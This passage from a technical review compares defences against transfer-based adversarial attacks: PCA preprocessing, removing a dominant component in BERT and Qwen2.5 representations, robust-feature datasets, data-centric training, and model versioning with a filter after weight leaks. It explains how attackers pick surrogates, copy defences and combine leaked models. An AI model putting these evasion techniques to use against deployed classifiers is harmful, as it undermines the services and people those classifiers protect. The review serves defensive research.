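| First 300 components, plus noise | 16.53% | 0.308 | 94.2% |
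| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 21.22% | 0.664 | 41.6% |

Training on 300 components nearly tripled the perturbation needed for a successful attack but also doubled the error rate. Using 800 components was a better trade-off, adding about one percentage point of error. Adversarial training made the model much more robust than either, but it also reduced accuracy more.

The change in gradients suggests that ordinary surrogates would match such a target less well. If one gradient has 4% of its squared length in the first 300 components and the other has 71.3%, their cosine can't exceed

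√(0.04 × 0.713) + √(0.96 × 0.287) ≈ 0.69

But this ceiling is too high to matter much, because Zhang and colleagues measured far lower cosines between ordinary networks, and attacks between such networks still transfer. Li, Cheng and colleagues ran no transfer attacks, so their results don't show whether the new gradients protect the target from an outsider.

The white-box figures also depend on how long the attack runs. One test combined the 300-component training with a loss function from another defence and used a perturbation budget of 8/255. The model classified 43.9% of images correctly after 10 attack steps but only 29.2% after 50. An adversarially trained model's accuracy fell only from 50.5% to 48.9%. The larger drop for the PCA model suggests that the shorter attack missed many adversarial examples, and an attack of more than 50 steps might lower its accuracy further.

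How well a defence based on principal components works can depend on the attack. In an MIT memo, *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) proposed a simple defence for cases where a measure based on principal components separates adversarial images from natural ones. It was very successful against the Carlini–Wagner attack, even with fairly large perturbations, but less so against others such as the fast gradient sign method, which is simpler and usually weaker against an undefended model. The defence is therefore probably responding to a pattern particular to the Carlini–Wagner attack, and an attacker could choose a method that leaves a different one.

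On non-image data, too, PCA has worked only under some conditions. In tests with recurrent networks on MHEALTH, the body-sensor dataset, the network that was hardest to attack used half of the principal components. But PCA helped consistently only when the number of components was close to the data's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe the data. Developers have to estimate this dimension, and an estimate that is too high or too low may remove the benefit.

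Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) examine sparse PCA, in which each component involves only some of the pixels. They hypothesise that sparsity improves robustness. It could do so because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε can shift a coefficient by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in its component. For a component of length 1, that sum is 28 if the component spreads evenly over all 784 pixels but only 7 if it spreads evenly over 49, so the attacker can shift the sparse coefficient only a quarter as far. However, the sparse coefficient may carry less information about the digit, and the gain applies only to per-pixel (L-infinity) budgets. Under an L2 budget, an attacker can shift both coefficients by the same amount.

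### Removing the strongest component from text

In language models, a defence from 2025 does the reverse and discards the strongest component. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, apply it to the model's internal representation of a sentence, not to its input. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. These lists form the rows of a matrix X, and the defence replaces X with

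X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

where v₁ is the strongest component of that particular sentence. (The calculation skips the usual centring step.) The developer then fine-tunes the whole model with this step built in.

The reasoning differs from that for photographs, where the leading components capture most of what a person sees. In these text representations, common words such as "the" tend to line up with the leading component, so it carries little information about the sentence's meaning. Wang, Xiao and colleagues argue that such a dominant direction gives attackers a predictable way to move the whole representation, and that removing it spreads the representation more evenly.

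The method was tested against three attacks that swap words for near-synonyms or introduce small typing errors. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, and the newer Qwen2.5 on SST2, a collection of film reviews.

| Model | Components removed | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 92.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% |
| BERT | 1 | 90.9% | 30.4% | 47.2% | 36.0% |
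| Qwen2.5 | None | 93.5% | 5.7% | 34.7% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 91.4% | 9.1% | 34.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 91.2% | 13.2% | 39.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 87.6% | 13.7% | 39.3% | 23.6% |

BERT improved considerably, although TextFooler still reduced its accuracy to 30%. Removing one component from Qwen2.5 made almost no difference against two of the three attacks, and removing three helped only modestly. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that models of Qwen's type have several strong directions instead of one. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger commercial language models.

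Removing the component accounts for only part of BERT's gain. The method also includes a step that mixes information between tokens, and with either part alone, accuracy under TextFooler was at most 16.1%. Some of the gain also comes from randomness, because the standard version estimates v₁ with a randomised calculation. Replacing this with an exact calculation lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 30.4% to 24.5%. These attacks choose each change by querying the model, so small random variations in its outputs may disrupt that choice.

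The experiments show that the defence makes a model harder to attack through queries. An attacker who crafts the text on a surrogate wouldn't face that difficulty, and the experiments don't include such an attacker, so they don't show whether the defence blocks transfer. All three attacks tested also date from before 2021.

### What if the attacker applies the same transformation?

An attacker who suspects that the target uses PCA can compute components from their own images and train a surrogate on the coefficients or on images rebuilt from them. Neither Bhagoji and colleagues nor Carlini and Wagner tested PCA against such a surrogate. How well this attack works depends first on whether different training images give different components.

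For two samples from one distribution, the components will usually be close. If two directions have variances λ₁ and λ₂ and the data are roughly normally distributed, then in a sample of N images the estimated component tilts from the first direction towards the second by an angle of about

√( λ₁λ₂ / N ) / |λ₁ − λ₂|

in radians. With variances of 2 and 1, half of MNIST (30,000 images) gives an angle of about 0.5 degrees, and even 300 images give only 4.7 degrees. Components with nearly equal variances are much harder to tell apart. That matters only around the cut-off, though, because mixing two components that the target keeps doesn't change which perturbations survive.

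An attacker with data from another source might find different components, but a perturbation can keep most of its length even when the two sets only partly match. Suppose both sides keep 20 components, and 15 of the attacker's directions lie within the target's set while the other five lie entirely outside it. A perturbation spread evenly over the attacker's 20 directions keeps √(15/20) ≈ 87% of its length after the target's preprocessing. The match may well be close for ordinary photographs, since the leading components of most photo collections are broad, smooth patterns of light and dark. Medical scans or sensor readings from different equipment could differ more.

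Keeping k secret adds little protection, because an attacker who is unsure of it can guess low. If the target keeps 20 components and the attacker guesses 10, the whole perturbation survives, although the attacker has fewer directions to choose from. If the attacker guesses 50, a perturbation spread evenly across those 50 components retains √(20/50) ≈ 63% of its length.

These calculations concern the length of the perturbation. Its direction within the shared components still depends on the two classifiers, which may have learned different boundaries. PCA leaves the ordinary obstacles to transfer in place and adds little to them once the attacker has a good copy of the preprocessing.

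Carlini and Wagner's tests of other defences suggest that attackers can copy a defence without the target's data. In one test, they split the MNIST training images in half and trained a surrogate on one half and a target on the other. With neither model defended, targeted attacks transferred 98% of the time, with an average L2 perturbation of 5.1. They then defended both models by training them to put adversarial examples in a separate class. The attacks again transferred 98% of the time, and the average perturbation rose only to 5.3.

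The perturbations in this test were large. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on an undefended network needed an average perturbation of only 2.05, and they note that people begin to notice the changes at about 3.81. Transfer between the halves therefore made the changes more visible, but almost all of that increase also occurred without the defence, so copying the defence cancelled most of its benefit.

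The same study also tests a detector that compares an image's internal features with those of training images in the predicted class. An attacker who built a copy of the detector from just 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used, needed no larger a perturbation to succeed than one who knew the defender's own detector. The attacker still knew the classifier's weights, so the test shows only that keeping the detector's data private added no protection.

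A developer might replace PCA with a secret random projection so that the attacker can't copy the transformation, but a random projection shrinks the image and the perturbation by about the same factor, so it doesn't filter out the perturbation. PCA filters perturbations because it shrinks them more than it shrinks the images. With 23 components on MNIST, it keeps 80% of the images' variance, or about 89% of their typical distance from the average image, but only 17% of the length of an evenly spread random perturbation. This difference comes from the statistics of the images, which an attacker with similar images can estimate as well as the developer can.

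## Does removing non-robust samples or features reduce transfer?

PCA discards patterns that vary little between images, whether or not they make a model easy to fool. A defender can instead target the patterns that do, called non-robust features. They can delete training images close to the decision boundary, or change every image so that its non-robust features no longer predict the label. They can also keep the original images and add a fixed set of adversarial examples, with their correct labels, before training starts.

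Adding, rewriting and deleting examples are easy to confuse, but the evidence for each is very different. Adding examples worked well against attackers who used ordinary surrogates, but much less well against attackers who had the added data. Rewriting has only one small transfer test, and deletion appears to have none.

### Deleting samples near the boundary

A sample is non-robust at a given budget if some perturbation within that budget changes the label the model predicts. For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest such L2 perturbation is the distance to the decision boundary, which has a simple formula, as in the PCA example. Deep networks have no such formula, so a developer has to attack each training image with a growing budget and record the budget at which the label changes. This recorded distance is only an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller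 perturbation.

Which samples count as non-robust also depends on the model. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Ilyas and colleagues trained classified 95.25% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 4.49% under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. If the training images are about as vulnerable, deleting every image that the model misclassifies under this attack would leave almost nothing to train on. With their adversarially trained model, the same rule would remove about 18% of the images, half of which that model misclassifies even without an attack.

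Deleting training points can tilt a classifier's boundary, as a small example shows. One class has training points at (4, 2) and (0, 1), and the other at (−4, −2) and (0, −1). A classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points places it along the horizontal axis, 1 unit from the inner points, (0, 1) and (0, −1), and 2 units from the outer points. If the defender deletes the inner points, the boundary tilts to become perpendicular to the line joining the outer points. Attacks computed on the attacker's surrogate, which is trained on all four points, still move inputs straight up or down. The table shows the perturbation needed in each case.

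| Input | Before deletion, any attack | After deletion, direct attack | After deletion, attack from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 2 | 4.47 | 10 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |

Deletion makes the outer input much safer, especially from the surrogate. But the deployed model will still receive inputs like the deleted ones. On these, the surrogate's attack works exactly as well as before, and a direct attack needs less than half the perturbation. An attacker who guessed the deletion rule and deleted the same points would also match the direct attack. A defender who tested only on inputs that passed the filter would miss these weaknesses.

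Deleting samples may also have no effect. If the outer points were at (0, 2) and (0, −2), the boundary would not move. Something similar could happen with photographs, because an image far from the boundary can contain the same non-robust features as one close to it.

No published study appears to have removed non-robust samples and then measured transfer from an outside surrogate. Results on white-box robustness can't replace that test, because white-box robustness and resistance to transfer can change by different amounts or in different directions. For the input at (0, 1), for example, white-box robustness fell by more than half while resistance to transfer stayed the same.

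### Rewriting images to remove non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues rewrote CIFAR-10 to test whether fragility comes from the data or from the way models train. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model adversarially, here with an L2 budget of 0.5, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. For each training image x, record g(x), the numbers this model computes just before its final layer.
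3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
4. Alter that image by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, until its own numbers are as close as possible to g(x). The result is the image x_r that minimises ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖.
5. Give x_r the label of x and put it in the new dataset.

The random starting image makes the non-robust features useless. Suppose x shows a cat and the random image shows a truck. The fourth step gives the truck picture the cat's robust features. Any fine texture that the robust model ignores should stay unchanged, although this is only an assumption of the method. Across the dataset, these textures come from all classes alike, so they don't help predict the label.

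Ilyas and colleagues then trained new models on the rewritten images in the ordinary way. The table gives their accuracy on ordinary test images, with and without white-box attacks.

| Training method and images | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, rewritten images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, rewritten images that started as noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
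| Ordinary, images rewritten with a non-robust model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Rewriting with a non-robust model gave no robustness, so the benefit comes from the features that the robust model selects. The benefit also persisted under longer attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent lowering accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

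But a defender needs an adversarially trained model to make the rewritten data, and that model is more accurate and more robust than any model they then train on that data. Distribution shift accounts for part of this gap. At a budget of 0.25, the model trained on rewritten data correctly classified 62.49% of rewritten test images but only about 48% of ordinary ones, which are what it would receive in use.

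The robustness also disappears quickly as the budget grows. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on rewritten data classified 21.8% of images correctly at an L2 budget of 0.5 but only 2.3% at 1.0, far worse than guessing. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, common in transfer studies, allows an L2 change of up to 1.74 on these images. Vaishnavi and colleagues conclude that the rewritten images still contain some non-robust features. Rewriting CIFAR-10 took them about six hours on one GPU, not counting the adversarial training.

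Removing every non-robust feature may be impossible, because some belong to the same parts of the picture as the robust ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, give the example of a cat's whiskers, a small pattern within a larger one that people recognise. They trained a model on data in which only non-robust features predicted the label, then tested it on CIFAR-10 images they had rewritten with robust models so that only robust features should have been useful. It scored 21% to 23%, about twice the rate for guessing. They take this as evidence that the two kinds of feature are entangled, but if the rewriting left some non-robust features behind, those could explain part of the score.

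All of these attacks on models trained with rewritten data were white-box. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) ran a transfer attack on such a model, trained on robust features, using an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the original CIFAR-10 as the surrogate. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255 for this target, but only 1/255 or 2/255 for targets trained on datasets built from non-robust features. They chose each budget to suit the target's vulnerability, which suggests that the target trained on robust features was much harder to fool. But the test doesn't show how much protection rewriting gave, because success rates can't be compared across budgets and there was no target trained on ordinary images.

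Gubri and colleagues studied when an attacker should stop training the surrogate. Stopping early improved transfer to targets trained on either robust or non-robust features, and the same stopping point worked best for all of them. An attacker can therefore strengthen the attack without knowing that the defender has modified the training data.

### Adding adversarial examples once, before training

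Ordinary adversarial training generates new adversarial examples throughout training, because the model's vulnerabilities change as it learns. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that a defender concerned only with transfer attacks can generate all the examples before training starts. They call this method data-centric robust learning.

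For CIFAR-10, they used projected gradient descent on ordinary networks to craft 100,000 adversarial examples, and added them to the 50,000 original images. They then took an ordinarily trained target and trained it for 30 more passes. The total of 150,000 images compares with 5 million for standard adversarial training, which crafts 50,000 new ones in each of 100 passes. (This count leaves out the work of training the networks that supply the examples.)

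Each pass uses only 50,000 pairs, each an original image and its adversarial version. The method ranks the pairs by margin, which is the model's confidence in the correct label minus its confidence in the most likely wrong one, averaged over the two images. It then trains on the pairs with the smallest margins. This is close to the reverse of deletion, since it favours the examples that a defender removing non-robust samples would discard. Selecting pairs this way gave higher accuracy than random selection on both ordinary and attacked images. This doesn't show what deletion would do in ordinary training, but it suggests that examples near the decision boundary can be the most useful.

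The table gives the target's accuracy against attacks from ordinary surrogates at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Target | Training | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Attack on several surrogates at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 93.85% | 49.46% | 10.18% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard adversarial | 84.66% | 84.11% | 82.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Data-centric | 83.83% | 88.60% | 87.06% |
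| PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary | 91.68% | 59.44% | 17.58% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 78.88% | 78.26% | 77.13% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Fast adversarial | 83.34% | 82.54% | 80.95% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Data-centric | 86.46% | 88.35% | 87.35% |

The data-centric method beat standard adversarial training against every transfer attack in the comparison. Its efficiency advantage is smaller than it first appears, because the fast version of adversarial training also used only 150,000 images.

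The data-centric models did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones. An attack can hardly make an image easier to recognise, so the models had probably learned to recognise the perturbations. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, which may therefore carry a trace of that label, and these models had trained on 100,000 examples of similar traces. Serrano and colleagues suspected that their deepfake detectors had done much the same, since the detectors lost their protection on images from a new source.

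If so, the protection should weaken when the attacker's perturbations look different, and it did. Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew more about the defence. Knowing the WideResNet's architecture didn't help, and the network kept 90.71% accuracy. An attacker who had the augmented dataset reduced accuracy to 53.12%, and one who also knew the training objective reduced it to 34.69%. For the smaller network, the figures were 86.32%, 67.55% and 42.51%.

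Here a difference in training data clearly protected the target, but the protection shrank once the attacker had the data. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows both the data and the objective as very close to a white-box attacker. But that attacker still has no access to the weights. An attacker could also run the public recipe on their own images to get a similar dataset. Yang and colleagues didn't test that case, so nobody knows whether the result would be closer to the 88.60% or the 34.69%.

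An extended version adds generated images, more kinds of attack and stronger augmentation. It kept 95.92% accuracy against the attack built on several surrogates, but only 31.47% against the attacker who knew the data and the objective. Neither version is meant to stop attackers who query the target. With 2,500 queries, one such attack cut the data-centric WideResNet's accuracy to 1.91%.

The journal version, *Data-Centric Robust Training for Defending Against Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), renames the method but keeps the main conclusion that crafting all the examples before training is enough to resist transfer.

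### Do robust models share the same weaknesses?

An image has many non-robust features, and two ordinary models may rely on different ones. It has fewer robust features, such as the shape of an animal's head or body. A defender who trains a model to rely on robust features may therefore make it more similar to other robust models, and so more vulnerable to an attacker whose surrogate is also robust.

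In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) varied the robustness of the surrogate, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They perturbed 1,000 images by up to 16/255, each towards a randomly chosen wrong label. The table shows how often ordinary target models gave the chosen label.

| L2 budget in the surrogate's adversarial training | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
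|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A slightly robust surrogate worked best against ordinary convolutional networks, as in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Springer and colleagues suggest that a more robust surrogate does not use many of the non-robust features these targets depend on, so its attacks leave those features unchanged. Against adversarially trained targets, attacks from ordinary surrogates hardly transferred, and success kept rising as the surrogate became more robust.

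In December 2025, *Defense That Attacks* reported an even stronger effect with untargeted attacks, which were most effective when both the surrogates and the targets were adversarially trained. Attacks from four small adversarially trained surrogates reduced the average accuracy of eight larger adversarially trained targets to 13.16%. Attacks from ordinary surrogates of the same designs reduced it to 48.09%, which was fairly little damage because these targets were only about 59% to 69% accurate on unaltered images. Ordinary targets kept 26.58% accuracy against the adversarially trained surrogates and 32.88% against the ordinary ones.

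In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, published a month earlier, attacks from defended surrogates worked better against defended targets than attacks from undefended ones. The best attack from a defended surrogate raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 17.19 percentage points, compared with 4.61 for the best from an undefended surrogate. The paper's separate ranking of 68 defended CIFAR-10 models seems to conflict with this, since more robust surrogates did not reliably produce stronger attacks, but that test left out undefended surrogates.

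The two findings are compatible. Whether the surrogate has had any robust training may greatly affect transfer, while further differences among robust models have little effect.

### Why the size of the effect varies so much

The next table compares three studies by the share of attacked images that the target misclassified. The figures for *On the Trade-Off* are averages over nine attacks, and its robust surrogate is only moderately robust. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, used plain projected gradient descent and counted only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. The other two studies also count images that the target misclassifies without an attack.

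| Study | Budget | Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | Robust surrogate, ordinary target | Ordinary surrogate, robust target | Robust surrogate, robust target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet | 16/255 | 67.1% | 73.4% | 51.9% | 86.8% |
| *On the Trade-Off*, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 77.4% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| *On the Trade-Off*, ImageNet | 4/255 | 57.4% | 32.4% | 30.0% | 32.6% |
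| *Shared Vulnerabilities*, ImageNet | 4/255 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.4% | 5.8% |

In every row, adversarial examples made on a robust surrogate fooled robust targets more often than those made on an ordinary one. The gap ranges from about 3 to 35 points, and the perturbation budget probably explains much of that variation. The models in *Defense That Attacks* had trained on perturbations of only 2/255, while the transfer test used 16/255. White-box attacks at 5/255 already cut the accuracy of most of these models to between 5% and 13%, so they had little robustness left at 16/255.

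With a large perturbation budget, attacks can also transfer between models that share no weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities* argues that at 16/255 a perturbation may damage the image's content so badly that many unrelated models fail. A robust surrogate makes this more likely, because fooling it requires changes to the large patterns that people also use. At that budget, plain projected gradient descent on a robust transformer fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50.

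At 4/255, such damage is less likely, and attacks between robust models succeeded only 5.8% of the time on average. This is partly because the targets were hard to fool even with white-box attacks, which succeeded on only 14% to 42% of images. Transferred attacks succeeded about an eighth to a quarter as often, depending on the target.

There is still some evidence of a shared weakness at the small budget. The same study mapped which pixel values each classifier was sensitive to and in which direction, then compared the maps by cosine similarity. It was close to zero whenever a pair included an ordinary model, but consistently positive between robust models, even those with different architectures.

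The studies' results also differ for ordinary targets. Attacks crafted on robust surrogates transferred to them slightly better than attacks crafted on ordinary surrogates in *Defense That Attacks*, but far worse in *On the Trade-Off*. The smaller perturbation budgets in the second paper probably contribute, since changing a robust feature takes a larger perturbation than changing a non-robust one. Its ordinary surrogates were also a strong baseline, because most of the nine attacks were designed to transfer well.

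All of these robust models were trained with adversarial training or similar defences, not on rewritten images. A model trained on rewritten images might share the weaknesses of the robust model that supplied its features, but nobody has tested transfer between a surrogate and a target that were both trained this way. Ilyas and colleagues published their rewritten CIFAR-10, so if a defender used that version, an attacker could download the same training data.

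An attacker who knows that the target is robust can choose a robust surrogate, so the defender has a reason to hide how they trained the target. *On the Trade-Off* estimates how much this secrecy helps by treating the choice of models as a game. For a single known attack, hiding whether the target was defended saved at most 1.04 percentage points of accuracy. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks, it saved nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. How the target was trained mattered far more. On CIFAR-10, ordinary surrogates raised the error rate of undefended targets by an average of 71 points, while even robust surrogates raised the error rate of defended targets by only 7 to 9 points.

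## Can a defender add data to set its model apart?

A defender can also keep the original training data and add artificial examples, so that the model learns something an attacker's model has not. Researchers at the University of Chicago developed this idea for owners whose model has already leaked. Attacks crafted on one leaked version usually failed on the next, but the protection weakened as more versions leaked. Another approach, training the defender's model on attacks made with public models, worked better than only making its gradients different from those of the public models.

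### Replacing a leaked model without new data

*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) considers a company whose model weights leak through a server breach or an insider. The thief can mount white-box attacks, so the company has to replace the model. Collecting new training data may be impractical. One set of about 10,000 skin-lesion images, for example, took 20 years to assemble. But a replacement trained on the old data will learn much the same decision boundary, so attacks crafted on the leaked model will probably fool it too.

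Each further leak makes the problem harder. A thief with three versions can look for a perturbation that fools all three, and such a perturbation is more likely to fool the fourth. The owner doesn't know in advance how many versions they will need, so they want a way to keep producing accurate models that each resist attacks crafted on all the earlier ones.

A model's owner can add hidden data to an existing class. These are artificial examples unrelated to the model's task. One version of an animal classifier might learn to call one kind of artificial image "cat", and the next version might learn to give that label to a different kind. Customers never submit such images, but learning them changes the model's decision boundary.

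### How one hidden point tilts a boundary

The theory covers linear support vector machines in two dimensions. For example, suppose class A has one training point at (4, 0) and class B has one at (−4, 0). The classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, along the vertical axis. If the owner adds a hidden point at (0, 4) to class A, the boundary becomes the diagonal x + y = 0. If the owner instead adds a hidden point at (0, −4) to class A for the next version, that version's boundary is the other diagonal, x − y = 0.

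An attacker who has the first version can make it misclassify an input at (−4, 0) by moving the input 2.83 units diagonally, to (−2, 2). The move leaves the input as far from the second version's boundary as before, so the attack doesn't transfer.

The example also shows why Ding and colleagues use a single point for each class they protect. If one version had both hidden points, their effects would cancel and the boundary would be vertical again. A single point should also interfere less with the original task. If the owner places the points at random, there is a 50% chance that both versions' boundaries tilt the same way, and attacks then transfer easily.

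An attacker with both versions is harder to stop. Moving the input slightly more than 4 units to the right crosses both diagonals and the original vertical boundary.

Ding and colleagues prove that an owner can choose the first two versions so that no input fools both, and can limit transfer in longer sequences. In one worked case, the limit is 17% for a sequence of four versions, 32% for six and 37% for eight. These figures compare areas, so they describe an attacker who picks at random, with equal probability, from all the inputs that fool an earlier version. A real attacker can instead search for inputs that fool several versions. In the experiments with neural networks, over 90% of the examples from a combined attack fooled every leaked version, so the separation in the theory did not appear in practice.

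### Choosing hidden data for a neural network

In a deep network, the hidden point lies among the model's internal features, not among the pixel values. The method has six steps:

1. The owner trains an ordinary model on the task and records the features it computes for each image.
2. They find images whose features lie far from their class average and multiply those features by 1.1 to 1.5, which usually moves them further out. Each result is a candidate hidden point.
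3. For each class they want to protect, they pick one point. They then alter about 2,000 computer-generated images until the ordinary model's features for them are close to that point.
4. They add some of these images to the training set under the protected class's label. By default, the number added is 20% of the class's original images.
5. They train a new model from scratch on the combined data, and repeat the process with other points until they have 50 candidates.
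6. After a leak, they craft attacks on all the leaked versions together, try them on the remaining candidates, and deploy the candidate that they fool least often.

The last step is a greedy search, which picks the best next version without planning for later ones. Ding and colleagues needed a search because distance didn't predict which hidden points would work. They measured the distance between the points in three ways, including the earth mover's distance, and found no meaningful correlation with either transfer or ordinary accuracy. The earlier linear example had already given a theoretical reason to distrust distance as a measure of safety.

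### How many leaks can the replacements survive?

The experiments used images of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), seven types of skin lesion and the faces of 1,283 people. All the attacks were targeted. The results below are for projected gradient descent with an L-infinity budget, which transferred best of the three attacks Ding and colleagues tried. The table gives the average transfer rate between pairs of versions in a sequence of eight, counting only adversarial examples that fooled the leaked version.

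| Task | Accuracy without hidden data | Average accuracy with hidden data | Budget | Transfer rate from one leaked version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 0.03 | 19% |
| Skin lesions | 88.7% | 90.5% | 0.05 | 13% |
| Faces | 98.9% | 98.6% | 0.25 | 2% |

Hidden data had little effect on accuracy and even helped on the small skin-lesion dataset, perhaps by acting as data augmentation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is close to the common 8/255 and the budget for faces is far larger, which makes the 2% more impressive.

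Attacks that combined several leaked versions did much better, as the next table shows for CIFAR-10. A cautious attacker submits only examples that fooled every leaked version. The last two columns show results with an added input filter from the group's earlier work.

| Leaked versions | Fooled at least one leaked version | Fooled every leaked version | At least one, with filter | Every one, with filter |
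|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| 3 | 35% | 36% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| 5 | 61% | 66% | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 71% | 77% | 25% | 27% |
| 7 | 75% | 84% | 22% | 28% |

The number of model versions that can leak before the defence fails depends on the attack success rate the owner will accept. With a limit of 20% on CIFAR-10, the defence survived one leak using hidden data alone and about four when the filter was added.

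The defence was clearly weaker when the hidden data was chosen at random rather than carefully. With random data, the combined attack succeeded more than 90% of the time from the third version onwards, and 99.9% of the time after seven leaks. Ding and colleagues also compared their method with using new random starting weights, reordering the training examples, and the gradient-diversity training from *TRS*. Their method had the lowest transfer rates. It also trained faster than *TRS*, taking 29 minutes for one pass through the training data for all 50 candidates, while eight *TRS* models took more than 100 minutes.

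These CIFAR-10 results cover attacks aimed at one protected class. When the owner protected three classes, the attack success rate after seven leaks rose from 75% to 86% without the filter, and from 23% to 27% with it. An attacker who chose an unprotected class might succeed more often. Ding and colleagues did not test their method on ImageNet, because training a pool of candidates would have taken too much computing power. They also left stronger combined attacks to later research. In other studies, better attack methods raised transfer rates considerably, so the figures in the table may be too low.

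### Filtering inputs that fit a leaked model too well

The filter comes from Neo, a system designed around randomly chosen hidden data (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022, *Post-breach Recovery*). The hidden data hardly reduced transfer and served mainly to make attacks from a leaked version of the model recognisable. With the filter off, those attacks still fooled the next version 86.6% of the time on average.

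An attacker optimises an adversarial example on the leaked model, so that model is usually almost certain of the wrong label. The new model may give the same label but with less confidence. For each input x, the filter computes

Δ(x) = max over leaked versions j of [ ℓ_new(x) − ℓ_j(x) ]

where each loss ℓ is calculated for the label that the new model gives x. Two similar models have nearly equal losses on an ordinary image, so Δ is close to 0. A large Δ means the input fits a leaked model suspiciously well, and the filter blocks it.

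On CIFAR-10, Δ averaged 1.62 for attacks crafted on one leaked version. If the leaked model is almost certain of the label, the new model's confidence in that label is then about 20%. When attackers optimised against seven versions together, the average Δ fell to 0.60, or a confidence of about 55%. These attacks fit each leaked version less closely and are harder to tell from ordinary images. The filter caught 81% of them, down from at least 99.8%.

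Shan and colleagues counted a model as recovered if targeted attacks succeeded no more than 20% of the time. Neo recovered from an average of 7.1 to 10.9 leaks, depending on the attack and which of four tasks, including ImageNet, they tested. At this setting, the filter blocked 5% of harmless inputs. That is a much bigger drawback than the loss of 0.7 points or less of accuracy from hidden data, especially for a medical service. With no false alarms, Neo recovered from about four leaks against projected gradient descent.

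Ding and colleagues report a less favourable result in their later retest on CIFAR-10, where attacks on a model with random hidden data and the filter succeeded 56% of the time after seven leaks. In the original CIFAR-10 test, Neo survived an average of 7.1 leaks with attack success limited to 20%. The retest added hidden data to only one class, while the original system added it to every class, which may partly explain the gap. When the retest protected three classes, the success rate was 49%.

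Shan and colleagues also adapted methods for training diverse models, deploying one model at a time. On CIFAR-10, *TRS* models survived 0.7 leaks on average. Models each trained on attacks crafted against the others survived 1.7, and also varying their architectures and optimisers lowered this to 1.3. These models apparently had no input filter, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Neo's advantage came from hidden data.

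The filter runs every input through all the leaked versions, so they have to stay on the server, and someone who breaks in for the first time gets all of them. Using the filter also takes longer. Checking a CIFAR-10 image took 35 milliseconds after seven leaks, compared with 5 for the model alone.

### What if nobody notices the leak, or the attacker copies the method?

Both systems start working only after the owner learns of a leak. Ding and colleagues argue that companies can detect breaches with existing security tools or trace them from later errors. Until then, the attacker has the weights of the model in use, and the hidden data gives little protection. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, white-box attacks on the leaked versions succeeded 97.2% of the time on average.

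An attacker who knows the method might also imitate the hidden data. Shan and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had the leaked versions, the image generator and 10% of the training data, but not the hidden images. The attacker tried to make each leaked version forget everything the generator could produce, then trained it on new hidden data of their own. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the number of leaks Neo withstood from 7.1 to 5.4. Randomly deleting some of a leaked model's weights and retraining it had a similar effect. On skin lesions, imitation weakened the attack, probably because the forgetting step damaged the models.

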